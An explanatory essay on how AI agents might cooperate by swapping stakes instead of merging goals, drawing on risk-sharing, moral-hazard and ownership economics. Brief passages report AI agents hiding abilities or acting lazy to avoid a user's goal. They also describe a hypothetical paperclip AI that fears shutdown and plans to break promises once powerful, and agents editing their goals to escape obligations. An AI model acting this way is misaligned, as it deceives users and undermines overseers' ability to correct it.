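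If the utilities are logarithmic, an extra dollar is worth less to an agent the more it already has. When A has *x* dollars and B has *y*, another dollar for A adds 0.8 ÷ *x* to the weighted sum, and another dollar for B adds 0.2 ÷ *y*. The best division makes these equal, so *x* is four times *y*. A gets $80 and B gets $20, so each agent's share of the money equals its weight.

Other utility functions give other divisions. A common family has a single parameter, relative risk aversion (ρ). When an agent's wealth grows by 1%, the value it places on an extra dollar falls by about ρ%. Linear utility has ρ = 0 and logarithmic utility has ρ = 1. If both agents have the same ρ, the division follows

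*x* ÷ *y* = (A's weight ÷ B's weight)^(1/ρ)

| Relative risk aversion ρ | A's share of the money at weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | Weight A needs for an 80% share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | No weight works |
| 0.5 | 94% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.94 |
| 4 | 59% | 0.996 |

Two agents bargaining over the weight before a merger need to know a good deal about each other's utility functions to tell what a weight of 0.8 would bring them. They also have to agree on units. If all of B's utility numbers were ten times as large, B's preferences would be the same, but a weight of 0.2 on B's utility would count for ten times as much. An 80% stake doesn't have this problem because it refers to money.

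A merged agent, however, can capture gains from trade without negotiating. Suppose, as before, that A wants forest and B wants telescopes, and that both have linear utilities. They have two sites of 100 hectares. A hectare of the first site is worth 2 to A and 1 to B, and a hectare of the second is worth 1 to A and 2 to B. If each agent gets half of each site, each ends up with 150. A merged agent with equal weights puts forest on the whole first site and telescopes on the whole second site, which gives each of them 200. Separate agents that each owned half of each site could get the same result by trading, but they would have to find and agree on the trade.

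### Drawing the weights by lot

If A and B have linear utilities and want to merge on 80/20 terms, a successor that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities will give everything to one of them. Writers on AI forums have proposed that the agents bargain over a probability instead of a weight. A and B would agree on an 80% chance that the successor maximises only A's utility and a 20% chance that it maximises only B's, and then make the draw. For an agent with linear utility, a 20% chance of $100 is worth as much as a certain $20, so B values this chance as much as a 20% share.

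A random draw is sometimes better than any division of resources. Dai's 2008 message about voluntary mergers describes one AI that wants to turn at least 60% of the universe into paperclips and another that wants to turn at least 60% into staples. Neither values a smaller amount, so a 50/50 division is worthless to both. A successor that gave the two goals equal weight would pursue whichever was slightly more likely to succeed. The AI with the less likely goal would foresee this and refuse to merge. If a fair coin toss chose the goal instead, each AI would have about a 50% chance of getting what it wants.

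Pratt and Zeckhauser (1989), in *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision*, give a more familiar example. One spouse wants a tennis holiday in the Bahamas, the other wants to go shopping in Paris, and each would rather stay at home than take the other's trip. If each values their own choice at 3, the other's at −1 and staying at home at 0, then tossing a coin between the trips is worth 1 to each, so both prefer it to staying at home.

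An agent that maximises expected utility never prefers a gamble to both of its possible results, because the gamble's value lies between theirs. The couple do prefer the coin toss to either trip, because either spouse can veto a trip. A single agent that weighted the spouses equally would value each trip at 1 and staying at home at 0, so it would book one of the trips without tossing a coin. The coin toss is part of the couple's agreement to merge, and the merged agent doesn't need it afterwards.

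The loser of the draw has a strong incentive to back out, so the forum proposals have both agents hand over their resources beforehand. Critics reply that A and B may want their successor to treat them both fairly in situations they haven't foreseen, and that a weighted sum of their utilities can't represent this. The objection is weaker if the utilities are linear, because such agents don't mind an 80% chance of getting nothing as long as the average is right. If an agent does mind, its utility isn't linear, and fixed weights can usually produce a division without a draw.

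### Partners with different attitudes to risk

Under full pooling, both agents want the largest pot, but they are sure to agree on a choice only when they know how large each pot will be. Suppose they can have a certain $1,000 or a gamble with equal chances of $400 and $1,800, which averages $1,100. If A's utility is linear, A prefers the gamble, whatever A's share of the pot. If B's utility is logarithmic, the gamble is worth the same to B as a certain pot of about $849, so B prefers the $1,000.

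A syndicate is a group of people who make a joint decision under uncertainty and share the result. In *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968), the economist Robert Wilson studied when such a group makes the same choices as one person with a single utility function and a single set of probabilities.

A risk-sharing treaty between insurers is efficient if no other treaty would make one of them better off without harming another. According to *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025), Karl Borch showed in 1962 that every efficient treaty amounts to pooling all the losses and dividing the total by some rule. There are infinitely many efficient rules, one for each choice of weights on the insurers' utilities, so efficiency alone doesn't determine the division.

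The answer to Wilson's question depends on the members' risk tolerance, which is higher for someone who accepts more risk for the same average gain. Pratt and Zeckhauser explain that a group whose members agree on the probabilities behaves simply if each member's risk tolerance is a straight-line function of its wealth, with the same slope for everyone. The main cases are groups in which all utilities are logarithmic, all have the same ρ, or all are exponential, meaning that risk tolerance doesn't change with wealth.

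In these groups, the efficient rule gives every member a fixed percentage of the total, sometimes with a fixed side payment. The group ranks risky options the same way under any efficient division of the proceeds. Its choices match those of one person whose risk tolerance is the sum of the members' tolerances. Pratt and Zeckhauser use the example of three oil companies that have a chance to buy a drilling lease. If the companies meet the condition, they can decide whether to buy the lease before they settle who gets what.

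Stakes work best for groups whose members should each get a fixed percentage of the pot, because that is what a stake provides under full pooling. With logarithmic utilities, any percentages will do, provided the pot contains everything the members own. With exponential utilities, the percentages have to be proportional to the members' risk tolerances. If A's tolerance is $300 and B's is $100, A should hold 75% of the pot and B 25%, and together they act like one agent with a tolerance of $400. If they split the pot equally instead, A will want to take some gambles that B rejects. Changing the weights on their utilities doesn't change the right percentages, only the fixed side payment between them.

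Two agents with identical utility functions, whatever their shape, also agree when they split the pot equally, because each compares the same amounts of money. That could apply to two copies of one AI system. If the split were 80/20, the copies might disagree, since the one with the smaller share would be poorer and might see the risk differently.

All other groups are harder to treat as one agent. Like the couple with the coin, such a group will sometimes accept a gamble between two options when it would reject either one on its own. Pratt and Zeckhauser prove that this can happen from almost any starting position, and call these cases "Horrors". How the members will divide the proceeds can also affect which of two options is better for the group.

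Fixed percentages are also inefficient for these groups. Suppose A's utility is logarithmic, B's is exponential, and the two are weighted equally. If the pot is measured in units of B's risk tolerance, B's efficient share is about 26% of a pot of 5 but only about 14% of a pot of 20, because A's risk tolerance grows with its wealth while B's stays constant. A fixed stake can't adjust to the size of the pot. *Efficient risk sharing* (2000) describes such nonlinear rules as the typical case when people are averse to risk, even if they agree on the probabilities.

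The losses from using fixed percentages can be large. Jensen, in *How suboptimal are linear sharing rules*, calculates what two investors lose when they have to put their money in one fund and divide it by a linear rule. They lose because the fund's investments suit neither of them perfectly and because the rule divides the results badly. The losses are significant if their attitudes to risk differ a lot. An investor with low risk aversion, such as one with logarithmic utility, can suffer severe losses or cause them for the other investor.

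### The case for adding utilities together

The best-known argument for a weighted sum is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, described in Pivato and Tchouante (2024). It applies to a society whose members all maximise expected utility and a planner who decides for all of them. If the planner also maximises expected utility and respects the members' unanimous preferences among risky options, the planner's utility function must be a weighted average of theirs.

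If A and B are both indifferent between two options, the planner must be too, so the planner's utility can depend only on A's and B's. In a lottery with equal chances of two outcomes, X and Y, the expected utility of A, B and the planner is in each case the average of their utilities for X and Y. The planner's utility must therefore be a function of A's and B's that preserves averages, and any such function is a weighted sum plus a constant.

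The theorem supports Dai's recipe for merging two AIs, but it doesn't determine which weights to choose. It also assumes known, objective probabilities, so all the members agree on how likely each outcome is. When beliefs differ, the weights may have to shift, as in Critch's work on machines that serve two players. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows how much they should shift.

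In their example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both would choose the second policy before seeing the cake.

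A robot with fixed weights can't follow that policy. If it puts a weight between one third and two thirds on Alice's utility, it always cuts the cake in half. If the weight is higher, it always gives the whole cake to Alice, and if it is lower, to Bob. At exactly one third or two thirds, the robot is indifferent between two of these actions, but Critch and Russell show that no way of breaking the tie gives both people 27.

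The optimal policy gives each person a starting weight and multiplies it by the probability that their beliefs assigned to the robot's observations. The robot then chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of expected utilities, each calculated from that person's own beliefs. People who predicted the observations better therefore gain priority. If everyone has the same beliefs, the relative weights never change, and the robot maximizes Harsanyi's weighted sum.

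Suppose two equal partners, A and B, think that an event has a 90% and a 50% chance of happening. If it happens, their weights become

A: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

B: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Dividing each by the total of 0.70 gives about 64% for A and 36% for B. If the event doesn't happen, the weights are 0.05 and 0.25, or about 17% for A and 83% for B. Fixed stakes would leave the weights at 50/50 in both cases.

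With logarithmic utilities, weights equal shares, so the best contract gives A 64% of the pot if the event happens and 17% if it doesn't. If the pot is the same size either way, A values this contract as much as a guaranteed 56% of the pot, and B values it as much as a guaranteed 55%. These add up to more than 100% because the partners disagree about the odds, and at least one of them must be wrong. Pratt and Zeckhauser acknowledge the argument that efficiency judged before the event is a less compelling standard when people's beliefs differ.

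The shifts also accumulate. If A and B repeat the same pair of predictions for five separate events, and all five happen, A's share of the priority rises from 50% to about 95%. The calculation resembles Bayes' rule for updating a probability on evidence, but the successor is settling a bet that both partners wanted to make when they built it, because each expected to win, rather than rewarding A for being right.

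Critch and Russell assume that the partners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. This is a strong assumption, since an agent would often change its mind on learning that its partner is 90% sure of something. The policy also works only if the partner that loses the bet accepts the result. An agent whose share had fallen from 50% to 5% would have a strong reason to leave the arrangement if it could.

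### Adding a bet to a stake

Agents can also disagree under full pooling if their beliefs differ. Suppose A and B split a pot equally and can invest in a project that adds $10 to the pot if some event happens and takes $20 from it otherwise. A thinks the event is 90% likely, so A expects the project to add $7. B thinks it is 50% likely, so B expects the project to lose $5.

The partners can resolve this with a separate bet. If both have exponential utilities with a risk tolerance of $100, the best bet has B pay A about $29 if the event happens and A pay B about $80 if it doesn't. By their own beliefs, A expects to gain about $18 and B about $26.

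The bet also changes how each agent values the project. B will now be poorer if the event happens, so an extra dollar in that case matters more to B. A will be poorer if the event doesn't happen, so A worries more about the project's losses. With the bet in place, both evaluate the project as if they thought the event was 75% likely. At that probability the project adds $2.50 on average, enough to outweigh the risk, so both approve it. The two fixed stakes and the bet make them act like a single agent, although neither has changed its beliefs.

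Pratt and Zeckhauser show that when the partners all have exponential utilities, their best bet on an event depends only on the event and their beliefs about it, so A and B can agree on the bet without knowing which projects they will consider later. When beliefs differ and the utilities aren't all exponential, the group's choices can again depend on how the members divide the proceeds, even if the utilities are logarithmic.

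*The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) corrected Wilson's main result on differing beliefs. For each event that might occur, a linear contract sets the percentage of the pot each member gets and a fixed sum to add or subtract. The paper showed that linear contracts are enough to make a group with different beliefs act as one decision-maker, but that some such groups can do so without them. A group does need linear contracts to act as one whatever its members believe. That is a point in favour of stakes for agents that expect their beliefs to change, as long as they can combine the stakes with bets.

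Critch and Russell think that contracts between parties with different beliefs already tend to contain hidden bets, and that spelling out the bets could make negotiations more likely to succeed. Their example is two nations that could either share a powerful AI system or race to build their own. If they disagree about how the world works, a shared system with fixed priorities may look worse to both than one that shifts its priorities as their predictions are tested.

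## What does a stake in another agent's resources leave out?

A passive stake gives its holder no say in how hard the other agent works, what it buys or how it uses its assets, and no protection against harm that leaves earnings unchanged. Agents with merged goals would take all of this into account. Extra contracts can fill some of these gaps, but mostly where both agents can see what happened.

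### Sharing the output but not the work

Suppose agent A produces 10 of income per unit of effort, and *e* units of effort cost it *e*² ÷ 2. This private cost might be computing time that A would rather use for something else, and it never appears in A's accounts. If A keeps all the income, it puts in 10 units, earns 100 and bears a cost of 50, which leaves a surplus of 50.

If A gives B 20% of its output, another unit of effort brings A only 8, so it stops at 8 units. It produces 80 at a cost of 32, and the surplus falls by 4% to 48. If A gives away half, it stops at 5 units and the surplus falls by 25% to 37.50. In general, when an agent keeps a share *s* of its output, the surplus shrinks by a fraction (1 − *s*)². A merged agent would still put in 10 units, because it would value B's part of the output as much as A's.

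Economists call this moral hazard. It conflicts with the reason for swapping stakes in the first place, since the swaps that end rivalry are also the ones that weaken effort most. Suppose the two firms in the quantity market each also run a repair business that has no rivals, where a unit of effort produces 30 and costs the same as before. A merged agent would earn 2,025 from the market and 450 from each repair business, or 2,925 in total. Two firms that swap stakes fall short of that:

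| Share each firm keeps | Lost through rivalry | Lost through less effort | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 225 | 0 | 225 |
| 90% | 165 | 9 | 174 |
| 80% | 108 | 36 | 144 |
| 72.5% | 68 | 68 | 136 |
| 60% | 17 | 144 | 161 |
| 50% | 0 | 225 | 225 |

An equal split is no better here than having no stakes, and the best swap leaves each firm with about 72.5% of its own earnings. If a unit of effort produced only 10, the best share would be about 53%.

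Ordinary costs don't cause this problem. In the quantity market, each firm deducts its unit cost of 10 before it pays its partner, so the partner bears part of that cost. Two AI agents could deduct effort in the same way if they could measure it, for example in hours of computing time. But B would know how many hours A had used, not how much A could have produced in them. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) notes that AI agents have sometimes hidden their abilities or acted lazy to avoid pursuing a user's goal.

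Agents that pool their output could also try a cleverer rule for dividing it. The economist Bengt Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that no such rule leads everyone to work efficiently if the members can see only the total output and always divide all of it. Border (2004) sets out the full proof in *Moral hazard in teams*. Suppose A and B should each put in 10 units and produce 200 together. If output is 1 short, nobody can tell who slacked, so deterring both agents means cutting each one's share by the full 1. That takes away 2 when only 1 is missing, so the team can't pay out everything it produced.

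A rule that sometimes withholds output can work. Suppose A and B each receive 100 if output reaches 200, and nothing if it falls short. If B puts in its 10 units, A prefers to do the same, at a cost of 50, rather than slack and lose the 100. (If B does nothing, A will do nothing too, because reaching the target alone would cost it 200.)

After a shortfall, though, both agents would rather share the 190 they made than lose it, so an outsider has to enforce the rule. If the outsider keeps the forfeited output, it has a reason to cause a shortfall. It could secretly pay A 110 to put in 9 units instead of 10, collect the 190 and keep 80. 鵜野 (2024), in *階層組織の失敗*, a review of a 1984 paper by Eswaran and Kotwal, describes the general risk that the outsider will misbehave. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, writes that withholding output doesn't generally bring about efficient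 effort when the members dislike risk. For such members, a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of them after a poor result, can succeed in more cases than any other rule that distributes the whole output.

Some language models respond to their share of the output almost exactly as the theory predicts. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) let a model either earn 0.35 points by answering its own question or pay a fee to uncover a hazard in another agent's task. Uncovering the hazard made the team succeed, which was worth 1 point, and the model received a set share of that point. With a fee of 0.10 points, a model that helped gave up 0.45 points, so helping was good for the team at any share but good for the model only if its share was above 45%.

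Across nine different fees, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra started helping at close to the predicted share, with average errors of 0.013 to 0.030. Nemotron never helped in the 405 decisions where helping would have left it 0.05 points worse off overall, and it helped in 404 of the 405 where helping would have left it 0.05 points better off.

The size of its share hardly affected Claude Fable 5, which helped in 98% of the decisions where helping left it worse off. Opus helped in 46% of such decisions, mostly ones further from the predicted share. Both models could say correctly which choice paid more, and in their written reasons they sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first. But Malenfant scripted the partner's behaviour in this test. When two copies of Fable played the whole game, Fable uncovered the hazard only 6% of the time at a fee of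 0.15, far less often than Sol did. A partner therefore can't rely on a model's generosity to make up for a small share.

### What the money buys

A stake in B gives A part of B's wealth, but no reason to value what B values. This matters most when the agents have some goals in common. Suppose A and B each control half of the world's resources. Each has a favourite good worth 1.0 per unit to itself and nothing to the other. A shared good, such as a scientific discovery, is worth 0.9 per unit to both, whichever of them produces it.

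Each agent gets more utility from a unit of its favourite good than from a unit of the shared good, so each buys its favourite and ends up with a utility of 0.5. If both had spent everything on the shared good, each would have had 0.9. Swapping stakes doesn't help, because each agent still spends its part of the wealth on its favourite. Even if they pool all their wealth and hold equal shares, each still gets 0.5.

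A merged agent that puts weight *w* on A's utility and 1 − *w* on B's would buy the shared good for any *w* between 0.1 and 0.9. A unit of the shared good adds 0.9 to the joint utility, while a unit of A's favourite adds *w* and a unit of B's favourite adds 1 − *w*.

Two separate agents can reach the same result with a contract in which each buys the shared good only if the other does. If B bought the shared good regardless, A could buy its favourite, still enjoy what B bought, and end up with 0.95.

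The same conflict can be far larger in bigger groups. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), an essay on how people might use resources in the far future, gives the example of a million people who each own a galaxy. Each values a private good a thousand times as much as a good that everyone cares about. If they all switched to the shared good, each would get the shared good from a million galaxies instead of the private good from one, and would be a thousand times better off by their own standards.

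Contracts work less well in a group of this size. If a contract needs every signature, one refusal cancels it. If it needs only 90%, each person can refuse and hope that enough others sign. In Forethought's model, such contracts usually fail with thousands to tens of millions of people unless the gains are extremely large.

Agents that can edit their own goals have another way to avoid contributing. An agent that expects such a deal could edit itself to stop valuing the shared good, so that nobody would ask it to contribute and the others would buy the good anyway. If every agent did this, nobody would buy it. The organiser could promise to offer the deal to everyone who had ever valued the good, but it would need a reliable record of everyone's past goals, and the agents might change their goals before the organiser made the promise.

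Forethought therefore prefers a government that can tax people to pay for shared goods. Merging wouldn't solve the problem for a large group either, because an agent that stayed out could keep buying its favourite and still enjoy the shared goods the merged group bought.

### Harm that never reaches the accounts

A stake in another agent's earnings leaves out harms that don't reduce anybody's earnings. Suppose A wants as much forest as possible, whoever owns it, and would pay up to 15 to save a forest that B owns. B can earn 10 by clearing it. If the two agents have swapped 30% of their earnings, B keeps 7 of the 10 and A receives 3. B therefore clears the forest, which leaves A 12 worse off. Full pooling wouldn't stop B, because B would still gain 5 and the loss of the forest still wouldn't reduce the pooled earnings. A merged agent that counted both goals in money would leave the forest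 standing, because the loss of 15 would outweigh the gain of 10.

A could instead pay B 9 to leave the forest alone. If such payments don't count as earnings under the swap, B would then have 9 rather than 7, and A would be 9 worse off rather than 12. But this would also give B a reason to threaten forests it had no other reason to clear. If B had to pay damages instead, A would have a reason to exaggerate how much it valued the forest. A stake doesn't depend on what either agent claims to value, so it avoids both problems but also doesn't account for the forest.

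*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) tested payments for restraint in a game where cars hold up an ambulance at a merge. The ambulance loses 100 points for each moment of delay, while a car loses only 1. The ambulance could offer a contract that paid each car according to how far behind the ambulance it was at the merge and charged any car still ahead. Agents that learned with these contracts earned significantly more in total than agents that each pursued only their own reward. Such contracts would be harder to use in practice, because in the game the researchers had already set the exact penalty for delay.

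### Survival and other things nobody can share

If A's goal is its own survival, it can't give B a 30% share of that goal. B's stake gives it an interest in A's earnings, which will usually lead it to keep A running, but only as long as B earns more that way than by shutting A down. Suppose A's business will earn 100 in total, of which B will receive 30. If B could shut A down, take its assets and earn 80 from them, B would be 50 better off, since nobody would be left to claim a share. Even if B had a 50% stake, it would be 30 better off.

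B could leave a deposit of more than 50 with a third party and forfeit it if A stopped running. The deposit would discourage B from shutting A down, but it couldn't compensate A afterwards. This matters much less if A only wants more forest, because someone else could spend the money on trees after A was gone.

Another option is for B to change its goals so that it cares whether A survives. A stake protects A only while somebody can enforce it, and a promise has the same weakness. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical AI that wants only to make paperclips and fears that its programmers will switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but realises it would break the promise once it was powerful enough not to fear them. It therefore rewrites its utility function to give their wishes and paperclips equal weight.

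Miller and colleagues think that an AI would change its goals in this way only if it expected the change to advance its old goals, cared how others would treat it, and had a utility function that others could at least partly observe. The AI in the story also worries that its earlier self may have secretly installed something that will restore the old goals, so merging goals also requires a thorough inspection.

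### Hidden earnings

A's stake in B is only worth something if B reports its earnings. After a 30% swap, B keeps 70 cents of each dollar it reports. If B can move the dollar into a separate entity on which A has no claim, at a loss of 10 cents, it keeps 90 cents. The corporate version is tunnelling, in which a controlling shareholder moves profits or assets out of a company it partly owns, for example by having that company buy supplies at inflated prices from another company the shareholder owns outright.

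B gains from diverting income whenever the cost of doing so is lower than A's stake, so larger stakes make it worthwhile to use schemes that waste more. Diversion also brings back the rivalry that the stakes were meant to soften. If both firms in the quantity market hid all their profits at a cost of 10%, neither would receive anything from the other. Each would go back to making 30 units and end up with 810, less than the 984 they would earn by honouring the swap or the 900 they would earn without stakes.

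Audits can prevent B from hiding money if the penalties are large enough. If an audit catches B 10% of the time, the penalty has to be more than $2 for each dollar hidden, because B gains 20 cents by hiding it.

Some benefits never appear as income. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, describe benefits such as perks that go directly to a firm's manager and don't show up in its accounts, so no contract can transfer them to another firm. Similarly, B could spend its income on improving its own abilities or running more copies of itself, and report the spending as a business cost. A's 30% stake would then apply only to the income left after that spending.

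The agents could prevent this by sharing revenue instead of profit, because revenue is harder to disguise. But each would then bear all of its own costs and receive only part of its revenue, so it would again have a reason to work less. Whether this is worse than the inflated costs that profit sharing encourages depends on how easily the agents can check each other's costs.

A merged agent has no partner to hide income from, but the two agents that create it still have to make sure beforehand that neither has kept anything back.

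### Who controls the assets

Grossman and Hart define ownership as the right to make every decision about an asset that no contract has settled. Suppose a publisher has a contract with a printer for a certain number of copies of a book, and then wants more. Whoever owns the press can decide whether to print them. The extra copies will probably be printed in either case, since both firms can gain from them, but the owner of the press can demand a larger part of the profit. A publisher who doesn't own the press and expects this has less reason to invest in the book.

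*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) points out that a firm can always obtain part of another firm's verifiable profit by contract, and needs ownership only if it wants control. In its example, a chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to a tycoon, but only on one particular yacht. The yacht's skipper is easy to replace. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the tycoon to agree. An equal three-way split would give the chef 80, which is less than the training costs, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef bargains only with the tycoon and gets 120, which makes the training worthwhile.

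Hart and Moore rule out profit sharing in their model, but a stake wouldn't solve the chef's problem. Suppose the skipper owns the yacht and owes the chef 30% of any income from it. The skipper can hold out for about 114 instead of 80, pay the chef 34 and still end up with 80. The chef receives less directly but also ends up with 80 once the 34 is included. The stake changes who pays whom, but the skipper can still keep the chef off the yacht. An AI agent that spent a lot of computing time learning to run another agent's data centre would be in the same position as the chef.

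The agents could give control to whichever of them most needs to invest, but the other, having lost control, might then invest less. Sharing control equally can be worse. In another version of the example, the chef's, skipper's and tycoon's investments are each worth 240, and the yacht's galley and hull are useless without each other. If the chef owns the galley and the skipper owns the hull, the chef and the skipper each get 120 from their own investments, and the tycoon gets 80. If the chef owns both, the chef gets 240 and the other two get 120 each. Two agents that exchanged parts of their assets as well as their income could therefore each end up with a veto when one veto would be enough.

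### How far side contracts can fill the gaps

Christoffersen and colleagues make the strongest case that agents don't need to merge. In their model, one agent proposes a contract that moves rewards between the agents depending on what each does, and any agent can reject it. In their prisoner's dilemma example, the contract requires anyone who defects to give the other 1.5 points. An agent then loses less by cooperating than by defecting, whether the other cooperates (1 rather than 1.5) or defects (1.5 rather than 2). Both agents are willing to sign because they would each lose 1 under the contract, whereas without it both would defect and lose 2.

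Agents that can write any such contract and observe everything will provably reach the highest possible total reward in every equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats. The proposer only has to leave the others as well off as they would be without a contract. It keeps the rest of the gain, so it wants the total to be as large as possible.

Assuming that agents can observe everything excludes some of the most serious gaps. A contract can reward effort only if somebody can measure it, and a clause against hiding income does nothing about income that nobody finds. Grossman and Hart also assume the opposite, that nobody can list in advance every use of an asset that might matter later.

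Writing the contracts also takes work. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), Willis and colleagues explain that agents agreeing on actions may need to specify what they would accept for every combination of actions in every situation. When Christoffersen and colleagues tested their idea, they chose the form of the contract by hand for each game, such as a payment for each piece of waste an agent removed from a river. Standard training didn't work well with four or eight agents in that game. Agents that first practised under randomly chosen contracts did better, earning at least as much as a single program that controlled all of them.

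Agents also need enough money to pay each other. The Coase theorem holds that parties who can bargain and pay each other freely will choose whatever produces the largest total value. Baliga and Sjöström note in *Decentralization and Collusion* (1998) that the theorem doesn't apply when limited liability caps what an agent can lose. If A had only 6 to spend, it couldn't pay B the 7 that B would need to leave the forest standing, even though A values the forest at 15.

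The agents may also have nothing to transfer that both value equally. Suppose A makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer in the shared-good example. B gets 0.5 without a deal, so A can ask B to spend all of its resources on the shared good while A spends only about a ninth of its own on it. B still gets 0.5 and A gets 0.94, for a total of 1.44, compared with 1.8 if both bought only the shared good. A chooses this because B has no better way to compensate A for buying more of the shared good.

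The proof also requires that only one agent can propose contracts. Christoffersen and colleagues show that if two or more can, the agents may end up with less than the highest total, because one agent can use its own contract to improve what it would get by rejecting another's. With a single proposer, the others gain nothing from the deal. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting how much a contract can transfer, which would make the result fairer but could lower the total.

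## Would self-interested agents choose to swap stakes?

Two rivals with no other competitors both earn more if they swap stakes, provided neither can get rid of its stake afterwards. With more firms, a swap may not happen even if it would benefit all of them, because each may do better by staying out while the others take part. AI agents that wanted to cooperate could face the same problem, and they would also have to compare a swap with ordinary trade and merging.

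### When a third firm stays out

Suppose three firms sell in the quantity market from earlier. Without stakes, each makes 22.5 units and earns 506. Firms 1 and 2 then swap stakes, so that each puts a weight of 0.25 on the other's profit. They cut their output to 20 units each, but firm 3 raises its output to 25, so the price rises only from 32.5 to 35. Firms 1 and 2 now earn 500 each, slightly less than before, while firm 3 earns 625.

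If all three firms swap stakes, each makes 20 units and earns 600, more than it would with no stakes. But if firms 1 and 2 have already swapped, firm 3 would earn 25 less by joining them.

A contract that takes effect only if all three sign would solve this. A firm that refused would earn 506 rather than 625, so it would do better to sign. The threat to cancel is believable because firms 1 and 2 would lose money by going ahead alone. As with Forethought's contracts for shared goods, such a contract gets much harder to arrange when thousands of parties have to sign.

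Full mergers can fail for the same reason. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds pointed out in 1983 that firms competing on quantity can lose by merging, a result known as the merger paradox. If firms 1 and 2 merged and their costs stayed the same, the merged firm would earn 900, less than the combined 1,012.50 they earned as separate firms. Firm 3 would also earn 900. In a market with five firms, four would have to merge to break even.

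Ma, Qin and Zeng (2021), in *Incentive and welfare implications of cross-holdings in oligopoly*, apply similar reasoning to stakes. But firms can choose the size of a stake, which they can't do with a merger. Firms in the *n*-firm quantity market gain from swapping small equal stakes if more than (*n* + 1) ÷ 2 of them take part. In a market of three firms, two aren't enough. In a market of five, four firms that put a weight of one third on each other's profits earn 253 each, compared with 225 if they merged or held no stakes.

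Benchekroun found the same threshold for firms that sell a non-renewable resource, if each firm's stock of the resource is small enough, and found that smaller groups can sometimes gain too. In that model, stakes can be more profitable than a merger, and they are less likely to attract a legal challenge.

The four firms would still have trouble holding the group together, because a firm that left while the other three kept their stakes in each other would earn 352 instead of 253. *Partial Ownership Arrangements and the Potential for Collusion* (Reitman, 1994) shows that with more than two identical firms choosing quantities (Cournot competition), such arrangements are never individually rational for every participant. Where rivalry is fiercer than in Cournot competition, some arrangement can work with any number of firms.

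Price competition between similar products shows why. Suppose each firm's price is 100 minus its own output and minus half of each rival's output. The table gives each firm's operating profit when the partners put a weight of 0.25 on each other:

| Who swaps stakes | Firms choose quantities, identical products | Firms choose prices, differing products |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 506 each | 759 each |
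| Firms 1 and 2 | 500 each, firm 3 earns 625 | 777 each, firm 3 earns 788 |
| All three | 600 each | 827 each |

When firms 1 and 2 raise their prices, firm 3 raises its price too instead of taking as many of their customers as it can. The pair gains without firm 3 in the swap, and firm 3 then gains by joining. Whether a swap between two agents will spread therefore depends on whether outsiders respond to the pair's restraint by showing restraint too. *The Anti-Competitive Effects of Minority Stake Acquisitions* (Nain and Wang, 2012) found that firms in competitive industries are more likely to buy minority stakes in rivals. This fits Reitman's result, though an industry can be competitive in many ways.

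A supplier's response can also make a swap unprofitable. *Downstream Cross-Holdings and Upstream R&D* (Hu, Monden and Mizuno, 2022) studies two firms that buy an input from the same supplier, which can invest in research to lower its own costs. If the two firms hold stakes in each other, they buy less of the input, so the supplier does less research and charges more per unit. When the research is cheap enough, the firms lose more from the higher input price than they gain from competing less.

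### Buying a stake without a swap

In a swap, each agent gives the other a stake in itself in exchange for a stake in the other. A firm that simply buys part of its rival is in a weaker position.

Suppose the quantity market has two firms and firm 1 buys 25% of firm 2. As in the earlier example of a one-way stake, the buyer cuts its output and its rival expands. Firm 1's operating profit falls from 900 to 803, while firm 2's rises to 1,071, so the stake is worth about 268. If firm 1 pays that much for it, the income from the stake only covers its price, and firm 1 is 97 worse off than if it had bought nothing.

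The two firms' combined profit has risen from 1,800 to 1,874, so some lower price would benefit both sides. Firm 1 gains if it pays less than about 171. Firm 2's owner keeps a 75% share, now worth 803, and so gains if the price is more than about 97.

Even 171 is less than 225, the value of a quarter of firm 2 before the purchase. A single owner might accept such a discount because the sale would raise the value of their remaining 75%. A small shareholder wouldn't, because she could keep her shares and benefit from everyone else's sales.

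*Optimal Cross Holding with Externalities and Strategic Interactions* (Clayton and Jorgensen, 2005) assumes that the buyer pays full value, citing Grossman and Hart on how small shareholders hold out in a takeover. Ma and colleagues argue that this problem doesn't arise with passive stakes, because the buyer isn't taking control. But in this example a small shareholder would gain by waiting even though firm 1 gets no control. A discount is more plausible if the target company itself issues the shares. Microsoft agreed to buy $150 million of non-voting stock directly from Apple in 1997, and Ma and colleagues note that the price was below market.

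Flath studied the buyer's problem in another article from 1991, *When Is It Rational for Firms to Acquire Silent Interest in Rivals?* According to Clayton and Jorgensen, Flath showed that if two firms compete on quantity and neither owns a stake in the other, neither will buy one. They also discuss Farrell and Shapiro (1990), who pointed out that a firm with a stake has an extra reason to buy more, since the purchase raises the value of the shares it already has. In the two-firm market with equal costs, this gain is never large enough to make buying more at full value worthwhile.

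If the two firms set prices for differentiated products (*d* = 0.5) and firm 1 buys 25% of firm 2, firm 1 raises its price and firm 2 follows. Firm 1's operating profit rises from 1,200 to 1,205, so it gains slightly even if it pays full value for the stake. Firm 2 gains more without buying anything, as its operating profit rises to 1,241.

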